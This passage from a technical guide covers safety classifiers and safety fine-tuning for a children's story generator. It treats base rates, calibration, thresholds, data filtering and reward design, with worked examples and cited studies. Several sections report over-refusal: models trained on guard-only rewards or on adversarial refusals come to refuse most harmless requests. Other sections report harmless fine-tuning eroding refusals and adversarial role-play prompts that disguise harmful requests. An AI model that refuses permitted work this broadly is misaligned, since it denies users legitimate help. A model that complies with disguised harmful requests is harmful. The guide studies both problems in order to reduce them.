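Precision depends on how common unsafe text is. If π is the share of texts that are unsafe, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The BERT classifier in the 2024 story generator had a recall of 0.97 and a false alarm rate of 0.38. If a generator wrote 10,000 stories and 5% were unsafe, this classifier would flag 485 of the 500 unsafe stories and 3,610 of the 9,500 acceptable ones. It would flag 4,095 stories in total, or 41%, and only 12% of those would be unsafe. With the same recall and a false alarm rate of 0.02, it would flag only 190 acceptable stories, and 72% of the flagged stories would be unsafe.

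| Share of stories that are unsafe | False alarm rate | Flags per 10,000 stories | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.38 | 8,933 | 94% |
| 87% | 0.02 | 8,465 | 99.7% |
| 5% | 0.38 | 4,095 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.02 | 675 | 72% |
| 1% | 0.38 | 3,859 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 295 | 33% |

The top two rows use roughly the 2024 study's mix of test stories. Precision looks excellent in both, despite their different false alarm rates, because there are so few acceptable stories to flag by mistake. Hu notes the extreme case, where a test set has only harmful items and a model that flags everything looks perfect.

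If fine-tuning cuts the unsafe share from 5% to 1%, as in the bottom rows, about two-thirds of flags are wrong, even with the good classifier. Some harms are much rarer. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and at that rate only about 2% of the good classifier's flags would be right.

A test set therefore needs far more acceptable texts than the 2024 study's thirteen. If a classifier flags none of 150 acceptable stories, its false positive rate is probably below 2%. With 1,000 such stories, a developer can measure a 2% rate to within about one percentage point.

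### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80 of every 100 texts with a score of 0.8 are unsafe. Classifiers often aren't calibrated, so a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance that the text is unsafe. The usual measure of this mismatch is expected calibration error. To compute it, the tester groups verdicts by the classifier's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 95% on 60 verdicts, of which 80% are right, and 70% on another 40, of which 65% are right. Its error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

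Guard models tend to be overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them and found average errors between 11% and 28% on responses. For several guards, most verdicts had confidence above 90%.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct miscalibrated scores. It divides the log odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant T that the developer fits on labeled texts. With T = 4, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.76 because its log odds fall from 4.6 to 1.15. Hu fitted values of T between 2.7 and 9.0 for six general-purpose models, which reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the texts' scores, so it can't make a classifier better at telling safe texts from unsafe ones.

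Adjusting the threshold can't help much when nearly all of a classifier's scores are at zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for text and images. The guard that returned only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%. For the guard that reasoned first, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A developer who needs an adjustable threshold should check how the scores are distributed before choosing a guard that reasons first.

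Calibration also depends on the share of texts that are harmful. Half of Hu's test items were harmful, so a calibrated score of 0.76 on that set means the odds that a text is harmful are about 3 to 1. If only 5% of texts are harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for the same text fall to about 1 to 6, a probability of 14%.

### Choosing the threshold

The simplest approach is to decide what false alarm rate to allow. For a rate of 5%, a developer scores 200 acceptable stories and sets the threshold so that ten of them score above it. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because only their order matters. Ovalle and colleagues advise treating the default of 0.5 as a starting point and choosing thresholds using a labeled sample of one's own texts. They also suggest different thresholds for different categories, so a publisher could be stricter about dangerous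 examples than about mild fright.

Another approach sets the threshold by how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed unsafe story has a loss of λ. If p is a calibrated probability that a story is unsafe, passing it has an expected loss of λp and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Flagging has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 10, the threshold is about 0.09, far below the usual 0.5.

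For uncalibrated scores, a developer can compare thresholds directly with the formula that Hu uses to compare models:

cost per text = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

The miss rate is one minus the recall. Take the invented classifier from the start, which had a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% at a threshold of 0.5, and 70% and 2.5% at 0.8. With λ = 10, the costs are:

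| | 5% of stories unsafe | 1% of stories unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 0.174 | 0.055 |
| No filter | 0.500 | 0.100 |

Before fine-tuning, the lower threshold is better. Afterwards, the higher threshold has half the expected loss of the lower one, which would be slightly worse than no filter. This result depends heavily on λ, however. With 1% of stories unsafe, the lower threshold becomes better again once a miss counts as worse than about 37 false alarms, and some publishers of children's books would surely give misses more weight than that.

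The same formula can change which model is best. In Hu's comparison, OLMo-2-7B missed more than half of the harmful items but had the lowest weighted error when at most 5% of items were harmful and misses and false positives were weighted equally. When misses were weighted ten times as heavily, models with lower miss rates did better.

### Rechecking on the fine-tuned generator's writing

A classifier's recall and false alarm rate depend on the data it is tested on. With the same decision rule, HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 4.9% of the safe responses in one test set and 27% in another. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's F1 was 60% on responses by Llama 2 and 91% on responses by Starling. Part of that gap may be due to how often each generator wrote something harmful, which also affects F1.

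Classifiers can also learn a writer's style instead of the policy. Lenin and colleagues trained a guard on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and in an early version the safe and unsafe answers came from different generators. The guard's accuracy on new pairs like these rose from 14% to 88%, but its average F1 on the six outside test sets rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of this gap to the generators' styles. A story classifier could fail in the same way if people wrote its gentle examples and a machine wrote the frightening ones. Fine-tuning the generator on the gentle stories would then make its prose look more human, so the classifier might pass its frightening scenes.

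Fine-tuning is especially likely to make probes less accurate, because it changes the activations they use as input. Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on five generators, and its recall on one set of harmful requests ranged from 59% to 91%. A developer should refit the probe after each round of fine-tuning.

The recheck needs careful sampling, since 1,000 random stories from a good generator might include only ten unsafe ones. Berlin and Swanda labeled 200 suspected positives and 1,000 likely negatives per category, then weighted the results to match real traffic. Suppose a fine-tuned generator writes 20,000 stories and the classifier flags 600. Editors read 200 of the flagged stories and find 66 unsafe, for an estimated 198 among all 600. They also read 1,000 of the 19,400 unflagged stories and find one unsafe, for an estimated 19 misses and a recall of about 91%. If they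 had found three, the estimated recall would be 77%. Most of the uncertainty comes from those few misses, so reading more unflagged stories, starting with those just below the threshold, would improve the estimate most.

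## Selecting and labelling the fine-tuning data

A developer can use the classifier to score every example in the fine-tuning collection. Examples that score above the threshold can then be dropped, tagged so that the generator can tell them from the rest, or given less weight in training. These methods deal with unsafe text in the collection. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also make a generator more willing to answer harmful requests, and these methods do much less to prevent that.

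### Three ways to use a score

Let ℓᵢ be the standard fine-tuning loss on example i, and let sᵢ be the classifier's score for its target text, from 0 (acceptable) to 1 (unsafe).

**Dropping** removes every example whose score is above the threshold τ. The loss becomes

L = Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ, where kᵢ = 1 if sᵢ ≤ τ and kᵢ = 0 otherwise

Suppose a publisher has 4,000 stories, of which 400 are unsafe, and a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Dropping the stories it flags removes 360 unsafe stories and 360 acceptable ones. Of the 3,280 that remain, 40 (1.2%) are unsafe. Raising the threshold might lower recall to 70% and the false alarm rate to 2.5%. The publisher would then keep 270 more acceptable stories, but 3.3% of what remains would be unsafe.

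False alarms matter less when selecting fine-tuning data than when filtering output, because no reader is waiting for the story. A developer with plenty of stories can therefore set a low threshold for flagging them. False alarms do more harm when they follow a pattern. If the classifier wrongly flags most stories that contain a wolf, hardly any wolves will remain in the fine-tuning data, and the generator's plots will become less varied.

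Averaging sentence scores can also hide a single high-scoring sentence in a long story. If one sentence in a 40-sentence story scores 0.95 and the others score 0.02, the average is 0.04, and the story stays in the data. Using the highest sentence score would catch it but cause more false alarms.

**Tagging** keeps every example and puts a label in front of it, "safe" if its score is at or below the threshold and "unsafe" otherwise. With prompt xᵢ, target yᵢ and tag cᵢ, the loss is

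L = − Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | cᵢ, xᵢ)

When a reader asks for a story, the software adds the safe tag to the request. The generator has learned from the frightening quests too, but it has also learned that they follow the other tag. If it learns the tags perfectly, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | safe, x) = P(y | x) × P(safe | x, y) / P(safe | x)

This is the same multiplication as in guided decoding, but the classifier doesn't have to run during generation. However, tagging doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes. The 40 unsafe stories it misses would be tagged as safe and would make up the same 1.2% of the stories with that tag.

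**Weighting** multiplies each example's loss by a number that falls as the score rises:

L = Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ, for example with wᵢ = exp(−sᵢ/β)

The constant β sets how sharply the weight falls. With β = 0.5, a story that scores 1 has a weight of 0.14, so the generator still learns to imitate it, but more weakly. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.00005, which is practically the same as dropping the story.

### How the methods compare

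Developers had used tags to control topic and style for years. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave the method its current form, conditional training, in which a classifier chooses a tag for each sentence. They tested it during pretraining, the initial training on general text before fine-tuning. Their models had 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

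Samples from the model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 with tagging. The team ran the same comparison for leaks of personal information and for badly formatted code. Dropping came first or second at reducing unwanted text in all three tests, but in the personal information and code tests it reduced general ability more than any other method. Weighting reduced unwanted text only slightly and still lowered general ability considerably.

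These results probably overstate the benefit of tagging somewhat. The classifier that chose the tags also scored the samples, so any toxic text it couldn't recognize counted as a success. Tagging also used finer labels than dropping, which relied on the average score of a whole document. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging sentences worked substantially better than tagging documents, so the finer labels may explain part of the advantage. Tagged models also used a less varied vocabulary. When another language model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic text, toxicity scores kept rising through all ten rounds for every method.

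Most publishers start from a ready-made generator and can add tags only during fine-tuning, which works less well than tagging throughout pretraining. In the test on personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with tags throughout pretraining and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half. The gap was wider when only the last tenth of training had tags.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap in a model with 1.7 billion weights. They inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text, then fine-tuned the finished model on harmless math problems and sent it harmful requests. The model trained with the tags in pretraining complied with about 8% of the requests, compared with about 30% for a model trained with them only in fine-tuning. A developer who tags a collection and later fine-tunes the generator on other data should therefore check that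 the tags still work.

The same study shows that dropping unsafe text can make a model less safe. When Maini and colleagues pretrained a model on only the safest text, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on everything. They think the model never learned how to respond to unsafe material because its training data contained none. Adding the milder unsafe texts, rewritten to explain the risks, lowered the figure to 33.6%. Adding refusals and moral lessons as well lowered it to 20.0%.

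This doesn't contradict the finding that dropping reduces toxic text, because Korbak's main test measured what a model writes when nobody asks for anything harmful, which is closer to the flower story. Rewriting is still worth considering for a small collection, because softening one frightening scene keeps the rest of the plot for training, which dropping the story would lose.

Some tags can be assigned without a safety classifier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tags each text with the web address it came from. Giving the model Wikipedia's address at the start of generation made its output less toxic. A publisher could similarly tag stories with the age range printed on the book.

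A tag can also be an output of the model. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained a model to produce a warning token whenever its own text is harmful or about to become so. The generator then serves as its own classifier, and the developer can combine it with a separate classifier that makes different mistakes.

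Dropped examples are still useful. *Two to Tango* (2026) warns against using harmful answers as targets to imitate but recommends them for training a classifier and for testing. A publisher could split the 360 unsafe stories from the example above between these two purposes, so that no story is used for both.

### A test on reading stories for young children

Shen and colleagues tried dropping and weighting on stories for children from kindergarten to second grade. The stories were written for a reading curriculum of 129 lessons, in each of which children practice certain sounds. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had each written ten stories per lesson, 2,580 in all. The team used these stories to fine-tune three generators with 8 billion parameters each.

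One version of each generator trained on all the stories equally. For a second version, the team kept only stories that were at least as good as the average on all five of its automatic measures, which left 996. The measures were reading difficulty, predictability of the wording, coherence, sentence complexity and toxicity. A third version used all 2,580 stories but weighted each one by the average of the same five measures, after rescaling each to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

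rᵢ = (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ + m₅) / 5

The team considered reinforcement learning but had too few stories for it. The results below include the Spache score, which estimates a text's grade level from its sentence length and unfamiliar words.

| Generator | Training | Spache grade | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | All stories | 4.05 | 0.01 |
| | Dropping | 3.38 | 0.01 |
| | Weighting | 2.71 | 0.01 |
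| Granite 3.3 | All stories | 3.52 | 0.06 |
| | Dropping | 3.38 | 0.00 |
| | Weighting | 2.56 | 0.02 |
| Apertus | All stories | 2.83 | 0.00 |
| | Dropping | 2.63 | 0.01 |
| | Weighting | 2.34 | 0.02 |

Weighting made the stories clearly easier to read, by more than a full grade for Llama 3. Its effect on toxicity is hard to judge because toxicity scores were already close to zero without any selection. Granite's score fell a little and Apertus's rose a little. A further version trained on simulated reading mistakes also stayed at 0.01 or 0.02. The study is therefore good evidence that weighting can control difficulty, but it provides very little evidence about safety.

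The formula would be a weak safeguard even if the collection contained more harmful stories. A story that scores 0.8 on the other four measures gets a weight of 0.84 with the best possible toxicity score and 0.64 with the worst, so the generator still learns about three-quarters as much from it with the worst score as with the best.

The toxicity classifier also scores text for rude and insulting language. It gave higher scores to stories with lines such as "you're too fat", which appeared in at most five of the 1,290 stories in each set. It would probably give a low score to the story of the girl lost in the forest, which contains no insults.

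Even the result on difficulty calls for some caution, because the team judged the stories with the same measures that set the weights, and the generators wrote for the same 129 lessons they had trained on. Weighting also made the stories of two generators more alike, while dropping examples made all three generators' stories less alike, although it left fewer than half as many examples to learn from.

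### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Developers train most ready-made generators to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a bedtime story that explains how to open a locked medicine cabinet. Fine-tuning can weaken this training even when every example is harmless. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the numbers a generator computes internally. They found that fine-tuned generators could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but were more inclined to comply with any request.

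Nearly every example in an ordinary fine-tuning collection shows a request followed by a helpful answer. A thousand pairs of story requests and stories, for instance, contain no refusals. A content filter can't detect this problem because it checks whether a text is unsafe, not how training on that text will change the generator.

Zhang's team tested this with Dolly, a public collection of general instructions and answers. They used the guard model Llama Guard 3 to rank the examples and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 rated safest. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests in the DirectHarm4 test, compared with 37% for a model trained on 1,000 random examples and 12.75% for the original model. A low score from the guard therefore didn't make an example safe to train on. The ranking was still somewhat informative, as training on the 1,000 examples rated most unsafe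 did even more damage.

The team's own filter measures compliance directly. It takes 100 harmful requests, each with one harmful answer and one refusal, and averages the generator's internal numbers over each kind of response. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, that points from refusing toward complying. The score of a training example is then

score = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

Here h(y′) is the average of the generator's internal numbers over the example's target answer, and h(y) is the same average for the answer the generator would have given on its own. A high score means the example pulls the generator toward compliance. To save computation, the filter estimates h(y) from the last token of the prompt, so it can rank 10,000 examples in half an hour on one graphics card. However, it needs access to the generator's internals.

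When fine-tuned on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the lowest scores, Llama 3 gave harmful answers only 2% of the time. In a more realistic test, the team took 10,000 examples from each of two collections and dropped the 20% with the highest scores.

| Generator | Collection | Original model | All examples | After dropping 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
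| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

The percentages are harmful-answer rates on DirectHarm4, as judged by Llama Guard. The filter helped every time and beat the four rival filters in the same test. But after training on filtered Dolly data, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests, nearly five times the original rate. This is probably because the remaining 8,000 examples also show helpful answers, and each may make the generator slightly more compliant, with the effect building up over the whole collection.

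Story collections may be especially risky in this respect. The highest-scoring examples in Dolly tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, such as a harmless reflection on being a parent. The lowest-scoring ones were short tasks such as sorting items or finding a fact in a passage. A children's story is both open-ended and long. Zhang and colleagues didn't test stories, but dropping a fifth of a collection is unlikely to solve the problem if nearly every example has these features.

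### Adding refusals back with a teacher model

A developer can also add refusals to the training data. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, use a second, teacher model to filter the examples and supply the refusals. They designed the method for companies that let customers upload their own training data, some of which may be openly harmful.

The teacher learns from 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. Its internal numbers for the two kinds of prompt differ in a consistent direction. If a customer's prompt points too far in the harmful direction, the method drops the example. The generator then trains on the rest with the loss

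L = (1/N) Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ + αT² × (1/M) Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ qⱼ)

The left-hand term is the dropping loss defined earlier, averaged over N customer examples. The right-hand term covers M safety prompts. For each prompt, KL measures how far the generator's next-token probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p. The temperature T evens out both distributions, and α sets how much safety counts relative to the customer's task.

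The generator copies the teacher's whole distribution over possible next words, not just one fixed refusal. This reduces cases where the safety examples and the customer's examples push a weight in opposite directions.

Ham and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured harmful answers and accuracy on math problems, which were the customer's task here.

| Filtering | Teacher's probabilities | Harmful answers | Math accuracy |
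|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.0% | 47.9% |
| No | Yes | 2.2% | 46.2% |
| Yes | No | 0.6% | 46.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Filtering produced nearly all of the safety gain but lowered accuracy, probably because it left less data. Adding the teacher's probabilities raised accuracy by more than filtering had lowered it. The top row has a low rate of harmful answers because even its data includes safety examples with ordinary refusals. A safety-trained model fine-tuned on the same mixture, with 10% harmful examples and no new refusals, gave harmful answers 16.2% of the time.

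A version of Llama Guard that the team had trained further also filtered well here, cutting that 16.2% to 1.9%. The bad examples in this experiment were openly harmful, so a content filter could detect them. It had failed on Dolly because nothing in the text was harmful.

The teacher's filter has two weaknesses for a story publisher. It wrongly dropped 23% of harmless general instructions, compared with only 2% of harmless math problems, and story requests are probably more like general instructions. It also checks only the prompt, so it would keep the request for a magical flower even if the target story were full of vengeful spirits. A publisher would also need to score the stories.

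### When refusals spread too far

Training on refusals can also make a generator decline requests it should accept. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured this in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* with adversarial prompts, which hide a harmful request inside a role-play or invented scenario. They collected 5,000 such prompts and had Llama 3 8B answer each 64 times. Three guard models voted on whether each answer was harmful.

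The team kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and harmless answers, and paired each with one of the model's own harmless answers. They then fine-tuned the model on half of these pairs, either the half whose prompts had most often produced harmful answers or a random half. In two further versions, they alternated the same pairs with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, each with a helpful answer.

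| Training examples | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless look-alikes | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 74–79% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

Without mixing, the model learned to refuse almost anything that resembled an attack. A child who typed "Pretend you're a pirate and tell me your secret plan to steal the moon" might well get a refusal. The model also refused about a third of ordinary harmless prompts. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless examples had a far smaller effect, so the adversarial examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused most of the damage.

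Mixing harmless look-alikes into the fine-tuning data reduced refusals of look-alikes from 74–84% to 30–51%, still well above the original 20–22%, but part of the safety gain was lost. A smaller model with 3 billion weights did worse, refusing 90–94% of look-alikes before the mixing and 52–72% after.

Gupta and colleagues chose look-alikes over ordinary harmless prompts because they help the generator learn which requests to answer and which to refuse. They didn't test a mixture with ordinary prompts, so the size of that advantage is unknown. For a story generator, useful pairs might include a request for a tale about a fox who tricks a crow out of some cheese, answered with a full story, and a request for a tale that teaches children to trick a pharmacist, answered with a refusal.

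### Choosing among the three

Dropping stories that clearly breach the policy is the best default. It is simple, works with any generator, and prevents the generator from learning from those stories. It can also remove good stories that were flagged by mistake, which matters more in a small collection. A publisher with 50,000 stories can lose a tenth of the good ones and still have enough for fine-tuning, but a publisher with 500 should have an editor check each flagged story and rewrite the borderline ones instead of discarding them.

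Tagging makes sense when the unsafe examples contain a lot that the generator needs, such as plot structure or unusual vocabulary, and the collection is large enough for the generator to learn the difference between safe and unsafe text. The developer must also control the prompt, because a tagged generator can still write the frightening version when given the unsafe tag. Tagging is therefore a poor choice for a children's generator that the developer plans to release, since anyone who downloads it could use that tag.

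Weighting suits qualities that come in degrees, such as reading level, but it is a poor way to enforce a limit. A story in which a wolf eats a child shouldn't stay in the collection, even at a reduced weight, just because its sentences are short and its vocabulary is easy. A publisher could also combine the methods by dropping that story, rewriting one in which a child spends too long alone in the dark, and weighting the remaining stories by how well they suit a six-year-old reader.

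## Training the generator on the classifier's scores

Filtering the fine-tuning data changes only which texts the generator imitates. Scoring its drafts during training targets its own mistakes, such as adding vengeful spirits to a story about a flower. But the generator writes thousands of drafts, any of which may contain unsafe text that the classifier misses, and training will reward that text.

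### From a score to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning. For each draft y that the generator writes for prompt x, the software computes a reward:

R = q(x, y) − λ p(unsafe | x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here q is a quality score from another model, p is the classifier's probability that the draft is unsafe, and λ sets how much safety counts. π is the draft's probability under the generator being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the starting generator. The β term lowers the reward of drafts that have become much more likely since training began. With β = 0.05, the reward of a draft that is now 100 times as likely falls by 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23.

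This penalty keeps the generator's outputs close to text that the scoring models can score reliably. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that as training moves a generator's outputs away from the examples its reward model learned from, the scores become less reliable.

One common version of a training step works like this:

1. The generator writes several drafts for the same prompt, often eight.
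2. The scoring models rate each draft, and the software computes R.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each draft's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the draft's advantage.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that drafts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

The next step uses new drafts from the updated generator. Here are invented scores for four drafts of the flower story, with λ = 1 and the β term left out:

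| Draft | Quality q | p(unsafe) | Safety-only reward, 1 − p | Reward with quality, q − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to write a story | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Bland story | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Good, gentle story | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Exciting story with vengeful spirits | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The safety-only reward gives the first three drafts the same advantage, +0.58, so training encourages the refusal as strongly as the good story. Over many prompts, refusals will earn a higher average reward, because the classifier occasionally flags a story but almost never flags a refusal. With the quality term, the advantages are −0.74, +0.13, +1.58 and −0.97, so training strongly encourages only the good story.

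The weight λ can be too small or too large. At λ = 0.5, the story with the spirits earns 0.45, more than the bland one. A very large λ trains the generator to refuse when the classifier raises false alarms. If the good story contained a harmless wolf and the classifier gave the story a score of 0.22, the refusal would earn more than the story once λ passed 4.

A probability also makes a better reward than a yes-or-no verdict. When all the drafts for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the scores. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the scores of Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities. With Jev's probability as the reward, 70–75% of the groups of drafts for harmful requests had identical rewards, compared with 92% when the researchers rounded the probability to a verdict.

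### Ranking drafts in pairs

A simpler alternative is to score the drafts once, before training, and keep only their order. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical method. The generator writes four drafts per prompt, and a larger model rates each one's safety from 1 to 5. The highest-rated draft becomes the preferred answer, y₊, and the lowest-rated becomes the rejected one, y₋. The developers drop a pair if one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because the generator might otherwise learn to prefer longer answers.

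Direct preference optimization then trains on these pairs with the loss

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the preferred draft 7.4 times as likely and the rejected draft a twentieth as likely, the loss falls to 0.47 with β = 0.1.

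Ranking by safety alone has the same weakness as a safety-only reward. The refusal, the bland story and the good story would tie for first, and breaking the tie at random could make the refusal the preferred answer. Ranking by q − p avoids this.

The source of the drafts matters too. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built pairs for six models in several ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts. The models were safest when both answers in each pair were their own drafts. Using GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones gave much worse results, although the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. The researchers concluded that the model was learning to recognize GPT-4o's style instead of what made an answer safe. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with human-written refusals, which made the model refuse too often and forget other skills.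 Its developers therefore used refusals that the model had written itself.

Preference pairs work best after supervised fine-tuning. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), training on pairs alone improved safety but made the text worse, while supervised fine-tuning followed by training on pairs produced text that was both fluent and safe. Pairs also become outdated during training, because they show the starting generator's mistakes, not the ones it makes later.

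### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares a safety-only reward with one that includes quality. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer at once or write out its reasoning first. The prompts were harmful requests, some plain and some disguised. The model answered each one eight times, and the team discarded prompts whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe. That left 13,700 samples with reasoning and 6,700 without.

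The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labeled both the reasoning and the answer "safe", and 0 otherwise, so a "controversial" label counted as a failure. The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score h from a separate model:

- R = min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- R = min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal
- R = h in all other cases

An unsafe answer can therefore never receive more than −10, however helpful it is. With the weighted formula, a high score for quality can offset an unsafe passage.

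| Mode | Training | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | Chat | Math | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| | Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| | Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning | None | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
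| | Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| | Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

All figures are percentages. The chat column shows the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, and the last three columns show scores on AIME, LiveCodeBench and GPQA.

The guard-only model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. The safety test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused at least 135 of the harmless ones. Its math, coding and science scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the excessive refusals.

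The hybrid reward made the model much safer without raising its refusal rate. Since about 90% of the test prompts were harmful, the model must usually have given a harmless reply instead of refusing. Its ability declined somewhat, most clearly in science with reasoning, where the score fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

The team measured safety with WildGuard and Qwen3-235B instead of Qwen3Guard, because Qwen3Guard had supplied the training reward. WildGuard rated 1.9% of the hybrid model's direct answers unsafe, and Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe. WildGuard is also a guard model and may miss some of the same unsafe answers as Qwen3Guard, so the higher figure is the more cautious one to plan with.

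Lee and colleagues also found that adding a quality term to the reward improved Llama's results. With Jev's probability as the safety reward, Llama's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in another. But its answers to ordinary requests won only 23% and 34% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a helpfulness score for ordinary prompts raised these win rates to 59% and 53%, and harmful answers fell further, to 1.7% and 3.3%. The same method worked less well on Qwen2.5 7B, whose win rates stayed below 50%. In one run, Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 18% to 70%.

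### Rewards built from several judgments

OpenAI tried a more detailed reward in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split a policy into simple statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology, judges the user or complies with the request. A language model estimates φᵢ, the probability that statement i is true, and the reward is

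R = R_help + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

R_help is an ordinary helpfulness score. The researchers generated ideal and flawed answers to each prompt and fitted the weights wᵢ so that the ideal answer received the highest reward. They labeled only 518 answers by hand, which they used to tune the instructions for the grading model.

| Training data or reward | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
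|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The researchers made these judgments themselves, on 353 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. The human ratings made the model overcautious. In a first attempt, it refused every harmless prompt in the test because the ratings included too few examples of bad refusals. But the rule-based method depends on a strong grading model. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%, and smaller graders led to more refusals of harmless requests.

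Rule-based rewards still tied the ideal response to the type of request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved to scoring the answer instead. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a detailed question about igniting fireworks material but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information.

Safe-completion training gives each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

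R = h × s

A severe violation has s = 0 and earns no reward, while a minor one loses only part of its reward. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative, so a thoughtful refusal can score higher than a curt one. If s is 1 − p, the four drafts of the flower story earn 0.10, 0.39, 0.88 and 0.09, and the developer doesn't have to choose a λ.

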